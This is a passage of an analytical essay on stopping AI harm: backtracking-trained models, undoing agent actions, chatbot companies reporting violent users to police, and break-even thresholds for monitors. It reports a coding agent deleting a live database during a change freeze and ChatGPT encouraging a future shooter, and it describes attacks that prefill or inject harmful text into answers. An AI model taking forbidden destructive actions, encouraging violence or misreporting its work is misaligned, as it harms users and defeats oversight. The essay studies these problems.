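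However, a correction can sometimes prevent the harm even after the user has read the text. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to clean a drain with bleach and ammonia, then adds that the mixture gives off poisonous gas. The user wants to stay safe, so the warning will probably work. Corrections help when the reader would want to know about the mistake, as with false medical claims, but they are nearly useless when the reader wanted the harmful part.

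This affects how a system should retract text. It can silently remove text the user has not seen, but doing so could be dangerous if the user may have seen it, because someone who has already gone to fetch the ammonia needs the warning.

### Training a model to take words back

In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained models to retract harmful text while still writing. The model produced a special reset marker, the software discarded everything written so far, and the model started again. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in this work, training on examples alone had weak effects and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved them considerably. A reset wastes a lot of good text if the only problem is one offensive comment after several pages of useful code.

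In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to go back only as far as the harmful passage. The model writes a marker, repeats the harmful passage, writes a second marker and gives a safe replacement. The training data came from 128,000 generated questions and answers in which the answer starts well but turns harmful. In 100 tests, an attacker had written the opening of the model's answer to lead into toxic text. Ordinary chat models continued unsafely in 52 to 69 percent of these tests, and the retrained models did so in 6 to 9 percent.

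*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports two drawbacks of the earlier method. Repeating the harmful passage is slow, and the training data had made the model's ordinary answers worse. A judge model chose a standard model's answers over them 71.8 percent of the time. The researchers replaced the repeated passage with a short command to go back by *x* tokens. They also made 300,000 new examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly how far back the model should go and how the answer should continue. With this data, the judge chose the two models' answers about equally often.

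Next came reinforcement learning, in which another model, the critic, examined each answer and determined its reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and retracts nothing | +1 |
| Writes something harmful, retracts it and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and retracts it, but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Retracts something harmless | −0.5 |
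| Writes something harmful and does not retract it | −1 |

This scoring works like the "golden bridge" of the abandonment defence, since a model that retracts a harmful passage and continues well scores as high as one that never wrote it. It is therefore open to the same objection, that it does little to discourage the model from starting a harmful passage.

The results give this objection some support. Ordinary chat models answered harmfully to 24 to 28 percent of a set of harmful requests, and the fully trained models to only 1 or 2 percent. But when Sel and colleagues prevented one of these models from retracting anything, its rate rose from 1 to 18 percent. That is not much better than the 22 percent for a model that had reinforcement learning without the rewards for retraction. They suggest that the training also teaches models to avoid harmful text in the first place, but most of the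 improvement seems to come from retraction. (Blocking the command may also have disrupted the model in other ways.)

Attacks that insert harmful text into the middle of an answer also rarely worked on these models, succeeding 3 to 7 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 81 percent for ordinary models. In both this test and the earlier one with attackers' openings, the attacker wrote the first harmful words, so a model that stops is declining to join someone else's wrong more than renouncing its own. The ordinary harmful requests are a better test of whether a model gives up something it began.

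The software holds the latest text in a small buffer so that it can remove retracted words before the user sees them. If the model retracts 60 tokens and the buffer holds only 20, the user may already have seen the other 40. An operator who relies on this method needs a buffer as long as the longest harmful passage the model is likely to write before retracting it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

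In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business founder's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had done so without permission. The report was useful, but it did not restore the data. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 documented incidents and concluded that what people can stop or undo depends on how the operator has set up the agent as well as on the model.

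Even a user who changes their mind in time may find it hard to stop an agent. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. Under German law, a person who wants to withdraw from a crime with several participants must generally prevent the crime, not just stop contributing. Someone who has set an agent to work on a fraud should likewise have to make sure the agent stops.

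Work that an agent has already started can also take effect after the agent stops. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Serving a Revisable World* that when a user interrupts an agent, the old run may still have output waiting for release. They gave each run a version and let only the current version publish output. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, the system released no outdated output.

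Undoing an agent's changes is harder than stopping the agent. Suppose an agent corrects entries in a company's remote database and saves a report of its changes on the user's computer. If the user restores only the computer, the report disappears but the database changes remain. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of local files and running programs. For each supported change to a remote service, it also records a *compensating action* that would reverse the change. This made administrative tasks take only 1 to 3 percent longer.

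Some actions have no compensating action, though, such as sending an email that someone has already read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compensation can itself fail, and that repeating an action is safe only if the first try did not go through or a repeat would do no harm. A tool can report a failure even though its action took effect. For example, a payment request may end in an error message after the money has been sent, and an agent that tries again could pay twice.

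People also disagree about what counts as a good repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for dealing with harm that an agent had caused, in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

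Li, CH-Wang and colleagues then trained a model on these judgments to choose among an agent's repair plans, and tested it on 50 computer tasks that began after the harm had occurred. Human judges rated the resulting repairs 120 Elo points above the basic agent's, which means preferring them in about two comparisons out of three. The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm, so it would not help an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake.

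### When stopping does the damage

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move 10,000 patient records to a new system, and the agent copies each record and then deletes the original. Finishing the job or never starting it would be safe. But if the agent stops after 6,000 records, the receptionists, who still use the old system, can't look up most of the patients or their allergies.

People can be criminally liable for walking away from a danger they created. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he did nothing about it once he noticed it.

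Database software avoids the problem on a small scale by grouping changes into *transactions*, which take effect either completely or not at all. A large migration rarely fits into one transaction, but the clinic's agent could copy and check all the records before deleting any, so that it could stop at any point before the deletions without losing anything. With the riskier method, an operator who becomes worried at record 6,000 has to choose between finishing, restoring the originals, and pausing while staff use both systems. Stopping immediately is clearly right only if the next action is more dangerous than leaving the work half done.

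Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation he has concerns about rather than stop partway through it. Claude should "ideally" raise its concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

This is good advice when the problem is visible at the start, but many problems appear only later. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that discovers evidence of a massive fraud midway through a task. In that case Anthropic prefers cautious responses such as raising concerns or declining to continue, so the agent can still stop partway. Anthropic also asks Claude to be open about any part of a task it is not doing. An agent that left the clinic's records split between two systems and reported success would violate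 that, whatever its reason for stopping.

Despite the surgeon comparison, Claude should stop a task when someone with the proper authority tells it to. It may object, but it should not lie or sabotage anything to continue. At record 6,000, it could explain that stopping will leave patients missing from the old system, and then it should stop if the clinic insists. The clinic then has to restore the records or finish the move itself, and until it does, someone at the front desk needs access to both systems. Anthropic accepts that such deference may sometimes lose something of value, and considers this worthwhile while nobody can reliably check whether a model's judgment deserves more trust.

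## When should a company act on a user's stated plans?

A chat can also record a plan that the user has not yet carried out. Over several weeks, someone may tell a chatbot whom they hate, which guns they want and what they intend to do. Even if the chatbot refuses to help every time, the person may remain just as dangerous. The company that runs the chatbot then has to decide whether to do more, such as closing the account or telling the police.

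### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The company's vice president of global policy later said in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police (O'Leary, 2026).

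On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. Six of the victims were under 14. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

Giansante reports in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that in 2025 some OpenAI employees thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had had an opportunity to notify the authorities and perhaps prevent the killings. He also called it unacceptable for companies to decide such matters alone.

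*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits go further, alleging that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies this. The disagreement matters because, if the lawsuits are right, the wrong people applied the threshold for the wrong reasons, whereas if OpenAI is right, its staff applied it honestly and the threshold itself was the problem.

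The judgment that no attack was imminent may have been literally correct, since the shooting came about eight months later. No one can know whether a report to the police would have prevented it. The police might have found no crime to charge and left, but they could have checked things OpenAI could not see, such as whether there were guns in the house.

The ban mainly addressed the question of attribution, since the user had broken the rules and lost the account for it. It achieved very little as an intervention because the shooter kept using ChatGPT through another account that OpenAI had not linked to the first.

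### OpenAI's old and revised criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers may now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today, under the revised criteria.

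OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement from April, describes the procedure:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave for signs of a violation.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They may dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. For a small number of serious cases, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
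4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The threshold has changed from planning to risk, which shifts the focus from evident intent towards likely harm. A user who writes incoherently about a school and a gun may be dangerous even without a plan that anyone could describe.

Target, means and timing were also a poor guide to who is dangerous, since a thriller writer may describe all three in detail while a real killer may mention none. However, a checklist is more predictable than the revised criteria, which leave more to the reviewers' judgment. "Imminent" has become especially hard to interpret. If the account from June 2025 now qualifies, a risk can be imminent eight months before the violence.

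If the revision began several months before late February 2026, as the dates in O'Leary's letter suggest, it probably began before the shooting. OpenAI might then have noticed this account again if it had re-examined the accounts it banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold should probably re-examine earlier bans in violent cases as a routine step.

OpenAI published its first figure for referrals on 30 October 2026, in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The company "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so there was roughly one referral in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

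The number of referrals does not show whether the threshold is in the right place, because they could have mostly uncovered real danger or mostly sent police to the homes of people who had been venting. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests or charges.

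### Palm Beach: a report to the FBI

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend in March 2026, a few weeks after their six-month relationship ended. The messages turned into threats, and Lopez (2026), in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, quotes one from the court documents: "I'm going to kill her by the end of this month." Zhou described waiting for her with flowers outside her gym and said that if she rejected him, he would shoot her and then himself.

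After a Florida man described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. An officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. Officers then went to check that the woman was safe.

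They learned that Zhou had been harassing her from numbers generated by phone apps, although she kept blocking them. On her 21st birthday he had sent her explicit threats of sexual assault, and one message was only the name of the place where she was. She had saved many of the messages but had not gone to the police. She was afraid of him, but she still had feelings for him and hoped he would not go further.

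Police arrested Zhou in May. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that the judge withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no formal conviction. He received eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and may not possess weapons or contact the woman. She approved the agreement.

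Zhou's lawyer, Steven Bell, attributed his conduct to "a very difficult mental health episode" and noted that he had no criminal record. Zhou had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but the defence said he did not own any, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

His guilty pleas establish that he stalked and threatened her, but not that he would have killed her. An AI-generated summary in an OECD incident database, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), describes the intervention as having "plausibly prevented harm", which is about as much as anyone can say about whether it prevented a murder. The benefit is more certain for the stalking, because it was already happening and nobody else had reported it.

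### Sydney: a charge based on a chat

On 18 October 2026, Australian police arrested a 29-year-old man after Interpol flagged his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that he allegedly told Claude he would go to a shopping centre "right now" and shoot children at a nearby daycare. He also allegedly mentioned a man accused of the December 2025 Bondi Beach shooting, in which 15 people died.

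The police charged him with using a carriage service, which in Australian law includes the internet, to menace, harass or offend. At a hearing the next day, prosecutors argued that releasing him could be "catastrophic". They told the court, "We're understanding what's in his mind with his interactions with the chatbot."

His lawyer, Danilo Rajkovic, said "there was no weight behind" the words. Rajkovic said the man had been asking Claude for help with an ear infection and had an outburst under stress. The man was a student with no criminal record who had lived in Australia for more than 17 years. The magistrates' court in Sutherland sent him into custody for a mental health assessment.

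Any claim about his purpose was therefore still an allegation at that point. Waiting even an hour could have been disastrous if he meant what he wrote, but if his lawyer is right, he had an earache and was jailed for losing his temper at software. The police could hardly have known which was true before they went to his door, so the visit is much easier to justify than any later punishment.

### Why nobody faced a charge of attempted murder

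Prosecutors did not charge an attempt to kill in either case. The Sydney man had allegedly announced an attack, but Singh reports no allegation that he had a gun or had set out for the daycare. He had barely prepared, and had done nothing "more than merely preparatory", as the English test for an attempt requires.

Zhou's case is somewhat closer to an attempt. His messages contained details about tracking the woman's schedule and location, and a prosecutor could have argued that this resembled the Model Penal Code's examples of a substantial step, which include following a victim and scouting the planned location of the crime. But Campbell was not guilty of an attempt when he was a yard from the post office, nor was Disanto after he hired a supposed contract killer. Given those cases, and because Zhou may not have owned a gun, a charge of attempted murder looks difficult.

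The three charges against Zhou avoided the problem because they were for offences he had already completed. His threats had reached the woman and frightened her, regardless of what he would have done in the gym's car park. The chats led the police to these offences, but the messages she had saved were independent evidence of them.

The Sydney charge is harder to assess because the only known recipient of the alleged threat was a chatbot. Nobody can frighten Claude in the sense that matters to the law of threats, and a person typing to a chatbot may not expect anyone else to read the message. The court will have to decide whether such a message can count as menacing under the carriage service offence.

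The police in Tumbler Ridge might not have had even that much to work with in June 2025. A report might therefore have led to little, but that is a poor reason for not making one, since officers can visit a worried family without arresting anyone.

### Chats as evidence of intent

A chat log may contain pages about what someone intends and nothing about what he has done, unlike J. W. C. Turner's imaginary film, which showed what the accused did but not what he intended. Chat logs are therefore most useful together with other evidence. In Palm Beach, detectives matched details in the chats to anonymous messages on the woman's phone. The match also connected Zhou himself to both sets of messages, which an account name alone could not do, since people share computers and passwords.

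Zhou's stated plan was to shoot if she rejected him. Like the robber's condition about the cashier, this condition does little to reduce his blame. It also hardly reduces the danger to her, since she had already rejected him.

Police may also see only half of the conversation. The file on Zhou contained his messages without ChatGPT's replies. In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in jail before his release with an electronic bracelet. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed.

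The meaning of a user's message can depend on what the chatbot said before it. "I would wait until he was asleep" may describe a real plan if it answers "Tell me what you are planning," but it describes fiction if it answers "What does the murderer do in chapter six?" The chatbot's replies may also show that it encouraged the user. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, reports that ChatGPT told the shooter, "You can still be twisted," and "Just be clever about it." Encouragement does not excuse a killer, but it is relevant to whether an idea was the user's own and to the company's responsibility.

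A company may have reasons, such as speed or privacy, to send only part of a conversation in an emergency. But once someone is in custody, the police and the defence should both have the whole conversation. A company that reports its own customers also has a stake in what its chatbot wrote to them, so it should not choose which parts a court sees.

### Privacy, venting and false reports

Many people use chatbots like a diary. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages, and a former reviewer who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. If users expect strangers to read their messages, some will stop writing, including people whom a calm conversation might have helped.

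OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access to users' information, work in secure systems and read what the automated systems have flagged. That limits how many employees see a given chat, but software still has to scan everyone's chats. A stronger reply is that people already accept limits on confidentiality when somebody's life is at stake. Therapists may break a confidence to prevent a killing, but a good therapist explains this at the first session. Chatbot users deserve a similarly clear warning, and a sentence in a policy document that hardly anyone opens is not clear enough.

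Fantasy and venting cause a different problem, because the words can be identical to a real threat. OpenAI acknowledges that people write about violence for fictional, historical and political reasons, or to express fear or anger, so it looks at context and at patterns across long conversations. Context should be enough to recognize most novelists. It helps less with someone who has been furious for weeks, because brooding and planning both produce long, repetitive records. In such cases, reviewers might look for signs that the plan extends into the real world, such as a real person's address, a purchase or an attempt to find out where somebody is. These details are still only the user's claims, but the police can check them.

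Mistaken reports to the police can do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and a person may lose a job or be detained for weeks before the mistake is discovered. Because so few people who write about killing go on to kill, even careful reviewers will report some who were never dangerous. Users can appeal a ban, but an appeal can't undo a report to the police. Sending reports abroad is also risky, since a violent joke about a president puts its author in more danger in some countries than in others.

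Defenders of early reporting can reply that police can make enquiries before they arrest anyone, and can find out things that a company cannot. This supports setting the threshold for a report well below the threshold for a charge, provided the company passes on its doubts as well as its suspicions. For example, knowing that a stated plan may be fiction helps an officer decide whether to bring a colleague or an armed unit.

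OpenAI plans to publish its first regular Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't listed the figures it will include. The most useful figure would be the number of referrals that police found justified, though OpenAI can only supply it if the police report back.

### Measures short of calling the police

A company has options between ignoring a user and calling the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced two in October alongside its figure for referrals. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account. The table lists these with OpenAI's other responses and an estimate of the harm each does if the user was harmless.

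| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gives less detail on subjects open to misuse | Recent chats show warning signs of violence | A less useful answer |
| Ends the chat | The user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone | A lost conversation |
| Pauses the account | It has ended several such chats | Days or weeks without the service |
| Bans the account | The user has broken the rules on violent activity | Loss of the account, unless an appeal succeeds |
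| Notifies the police | The risk to others is imminent and credible | A police visit, and possibly an arrest |

A company can reasonably take less severe measures earlier and on weaker evidence. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI is restricting practical information about weapons and security systems even without any sign of violent intent. Applying this rule to someone doesn't imply that they are planning violence.

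But a user who loses a chat or an account is still angry and may move to another chatbot. Ending the conversation can also remove the one participant that was trying to calm the person down. Tumbler Ridge suggests that when a company bans a user for violent content, it should at least decide separately whether anyone is in danger, and perhaps review the case again if the user comes back.

### Who sets the threshold

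No clear legal framework in Canada requires AI companies to report dangerous users. Giansante contrasts them with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report patients who pose a serious threat. She argues that a company that sets its own threshold for reporting and faces no consequences for getting it wrong will tend not to act.

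A legal duty to report would be an improvement because it would make the threshold public and the same for every company. But the cases would be no easier, since a legislature would still have to choose between words such as "planning" and "risk". If a company faced heavy penalties for staying silent and none for a false alarm, its lawyers would probably advise it to report almost everyone who sounded angry.

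Therapists have had a similar duty for decades. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The patient in that case had told a psychologist he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man, thought he seemed rational and let him go. About two months later he killed the woman, whom nobody had warned.

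In Palm Beach, the officers went to see the woman. OpenAI could not have done that itself. A company often will not know who the target is, so its report to the police needs to include enough information for them to find that person.

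## Should intervention follow completed harm, likely harm or evident intent?

A late threshold for intervention can allow preventable harm, while an early one can stop people and programs that would have done nothing wrong.

A **completed harm** rule allows intervention only after the damage is visible, so it rarely stops anything innocent. When it fails, it is usually because the intervention came too late. The rule works best where each harm is small and easy to repair. If an agent is filing documents in a folder that has a full backup, for example, waiting for the first misfiled document is less disruptive than questioning every move.

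A **likely harm** test covers accidental as well as intended harm, and it allows intervention while it can still help. Its most common error is a false alarm, because most things that look dangerous turn out not to be. It works best where the harm would be grave or permanent and the operator has some idea how often such harm occurs, for example with agents that make payments or delete records.

**Evident intent** can justify the earliest intervention. If a man says he will kill his former girlfriend, there is reason to intervene before he has chosen a weapon or a day. But this test misses unintended harm, which may be most of the harm that AI agents do, and a story or an outburst is sometimes mistaken for a plan. The test works better for judging a person over weeks of conversation than for judging a single sentence.

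Likely harm is the best general rule of the three, mainly because it can take account of the other two. The amount of harm already done affects how much stopping can still prevent, and intent affects how likely further harm is.

### A break-even rule

How likely does harm have to be? When Alexander and Smith (2011), in *Introduction to the 2011 Editors’ Symposium*, presented a set of papers on restricting people's liberty to prevent harm, they called this question "undertheorized and largely unaddressed". A simple answer needs four quantities:

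- *p*, the probability that the sequence ends in harm if nobody stops it;
- *H*, the size of that harm;
- *s*, the share of the harm that stopping now would still prevent;
- *C*, the cost of stopping a sequence that would have been harmless.

The rule is to stop when

p × H × s > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the harm that stopping can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of stopping by mistake. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

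p* = C / (C + H × s)

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and a needless interruption counts as a loss of 10 because someone has to come back from lunch to approve the deletion. If the folder may hold a clinic's only copy of its patient records, the harm might be 1,000. Nothing has been deleted yet, so *s* is 1 and the break-even probability is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If the folder may hold some old newsletters that a colleague still wants, the harm might be 20, and the break-even probability is 10/30, or about 33 percent. A monitor that estimates a 5 percent probability of harm should therefore stop the first deletion and allow the second.

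If half the files are already gone, *s* falls to 0.5 and the figures rise to about 2 and 50 percent. Waiting for completed harm means waiting until all the files are gone, when *s* is 0 and stopping achieves nothing, however certain the harm is.

A rough guess is good enough when the harm is much larger than the loss from interrupting, even though nobody can put patient records and a spoiled lunch on one exact scale. If the records were worth 500 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would only rise from 1 to 2 percent. The rule also leaves out any damage that stopping itself causes. Stopping a half-finished transfer of records does cause damage, and the operator should add it to the loss from interrupting.

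Every operator who picks a cut-off has weighed missed harms against false alarms, usually without writing the weights down. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) gives explicit weights for a guard that screens users' requests before they reach a model. It counts a missed violation as 1 and a false alarm as more than 2. Under the break-even rule, those weights would mean stopping a request only when the probability of harm is above two thirds. That threshold is reasonable for a service where people mostly ask about the law, but it would be reckless for requests about nerve agents.

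### Waiting for better evidence

The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but an operator can often let the agent take one more step and then decide. Suppose the council's agent has entered a debt-collection firm's address in an email, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is about to leak the tenants' data. A leak would do 100 units of harm, and blocking an honest message would do 10. The 20 percent chance is above the break-even probability of about 9 percent, so the rule favours stopping. The expected harm is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from stopping and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from never stopping.

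However, nothing has left the council yet. Suppose the next step looks suspicious in 90 percent of leaks and in 10 percent of honest runs. If the monitor waits for that step and blocks the message only if it looks suspicious, the expected cost has two parts:

- leaks that it misses: 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2;
- honest messages that it blocks: 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8.

The total is 2.8, much better than 8. Waiting pays because the monitor learns something while the harm is still fully preventable.

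Waiting is less valuable if part of the harm happens in the meantime. If one more step made 10 percent of the harm irreversible, the loss from waiting would be 4.6, which is still better than stopping at once. At 30 percent, the loss would be 8.2, which is slightly worse. At the last step where the harm can still be prevented, waiting lets all of it happen, just as never stopping would, so the simple rule applies unchanged.

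This is a good reason for StepSafe's practice of asking first and stopping later. A live monitor has only the history so far, so it can't identify the last preventable step. An operator should therefore treat any irreversible step as if it might be that step. The operator can also make more time, for instance by holding outgoing emails for a minute or keeping deleted files for a week.

### When dangerous cases are rare

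People easily overestimate *p* when danger is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector flags 99 percent of the dangerous conversations and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10 million conversations.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,899,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

There are about 1,010 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged conversation has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. That is below even the 1 percent break-even probability for the patient records. The alarm still raises the estimated probability of danger about a hundredfold, which may justify a minor response, such as a question or a closer look, but not a drastic one.

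Further checks help if they make different mistakes. Each alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of danger by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to about 1 to 1,010 after one alarm. A second, independent alarm would raise them to about 1 to 10 (a probability of 9 percent), and a third to nearly 10 to 1 (91 percent). But two detectors that both react to the word "overdose" are not independent, so the second adds very little information. A person who reads the whole conversation, or a fact from outside it, usually helps more than another detector.

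For rare dangers, wrongly flagging fewer harmless conversations reduces the ratio of false alarms to true ones much more than catching the last few dangerous cases. If the detector caught only 80 percent of dangerous conversations, there would be 1,250 false alarms for each true one instead of 1,010. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations rather than 1 percent, the 1,010 would fall to 101.

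Chen's results show that guards can improve a lot, but that the improvement is hard to measure. The test included 238 legitimate questions containing alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. Before it was trained on questions of this kind, a guard wrongly flagged 85 of them (35.7 percent), compared with one afterwards.

That is a big improvement, but with one mistake in 238, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 2.3 percent. Over 10 million harmless questions, that would be between about 1,000 and 230,000 false alarms. An operator who expects dangers to be rare needs a test with many thousands of harmless cases, preferably from real use.

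Chen also ran the checks in order of how much compute they needed. In a trial of 130 requests, a fast classifier decided 123 and sent the seven it was unsure about to a larger model. This is a good way to make a careful second look practical, but it doesn't catch cases where the fast classifier is confident and wrong.

### Intent as evidence

Intent enters the break-even rule because people who mean to do harm are more likely to do it. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask which cleaning products give off poisonous gas wants to hurt somebody. One user adds that his flatmate must not notice the smell. If half of the dangerous users would write something like this, and only one in 500 of the others, the remark multiplies the odds by 250. The probability of danger goes from 0.1 percent to about 20 percent. (These numbers are invented, but a single sentence can easily matter this much.)

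Intent also makes harm harder to avert. A user who wanted the harm may rephrase the request, open another account or try another company's chatbot, while someone who set off a harmful sequence by accident will usually be glad that it stopped. Evident intent raises *p* but lowers *s*, the share of the harm that stopping one answer prevents. Cutting off a determined user's answer may be right but far from sufficient.

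A plan that cannot work is a good test of whether intent should count for anything beyond this. Hasnas's *Once More unto the Breach* gives a fuller version of the doll-and-pins case. Jean-Claude, a voodoo practitioner who has fled Haiti, drives a needle through a doll of a former member of the dictator's secret police, firmly believing that this will kill the man. Suppose Jean-Claude had first asked a chatbot for a sewing pattern for the doll.

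The doll can't hurt anyone, so the break-even rule gives no reason to withhold the pattern. Jean-Claude may still be dangerous, because someone who tries to harm a person with a doll might later try a knife, but refusing him the pattern would not prevent that. His hatred is a good reason for the chatbot to ask him about it, and perhaps for a person to read the conversation.

Many people will still feel that the chatbot should refuse, and on the intent view of blame Jean-Claude is attempting murder. They have a point, since a shopkeeper who knew what the needle was for could decently refuse to sell it, and a company doesn't have to help with a project it finds vile. But this reason concerns the helper's own conduct, so it supports declining the request, but not suspending Jean-Claude's account or calling the police about the doll alone.

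His malice also weakens any complaint he might make about losing the pattern, so an operator can give that loss little weight. But only harm that he might really do can justify going further than a refusal.

Operators should be slow to decide that a plan is hopeless, though. A guard model may be wrong about the chemistry, and even if a poisoning scheme would fail, a chatbot that explains why may show the user how to make it work.

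### The case against acting early

The break-even rule treats a person who might do harm much like a machine that might break down. Katz (2022), in *Preempting Oneself*, quotes an argument against this from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If a country spins a roulette wheel that has a 2.5 percent chance of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour, Nozick thinks the neighbour may act in self-defence. But if the country is only arming itself, the neighbour is not permitted to attack, even if the chance of war is also 2.5 percent. Something besides probability must therefore matter. The most natural explanation is that the arming country still has to make a wrongful choice, which it may never do.

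The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner make a longer case for restraint in *Preventive Justice* (2014), which grew out of a University of Oxford project of the same name that sought principles to guide and limit coercive prevention. According to Carvalho's *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015), they accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm but hold that it also has a duty of justice towards the people it restrains. They worry that protection usually takes priority.

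In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Zedner gives some reasons for concern about punishing people before they do wrong. Such punishment treats people as guilty while they are innocent. It takes away their chance to choose rightly, which Zedner, following the philosopher Saul Smilansky, calls the "window of moral opportunity". It also relies on predictions that are much less certain than they sound.

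Ashworth told Tzannetaki and Billis, in *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*, that English law has about 25 kinds of preventive order, most of which a court can make without a criminal trial. For example, a court can ban someone from going near a playground if it thinks they may be a danger to children. Breaking the order is a crime, often punishable by up to five years in prison. This is worrying because a person can go to prison for a walk that would be lawful for anyone else, based on a finding made without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

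In the same interview, Zedner illustrates the issue of fair warning with the example of councils, which can ban things like sleeping or swearing in public and announce the ban only on small notices stuck to lampposts. Anyone who breaks the ban faces a £50 fine, which can rise to £1,000 in court.

Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, argues that even certainty that someone will commit a crime does not always justify harming him beforehand. On his view, punishment is just only if the crime actually happens, and for all we know, a future crime is not yet part of the actual world. Imminence is the closest substitute for the crime actually happening. The case for harming someone is therefore much weaker when the crime is still far off, if that case rests partly on the claim that he would have deserved the harm for the crime.

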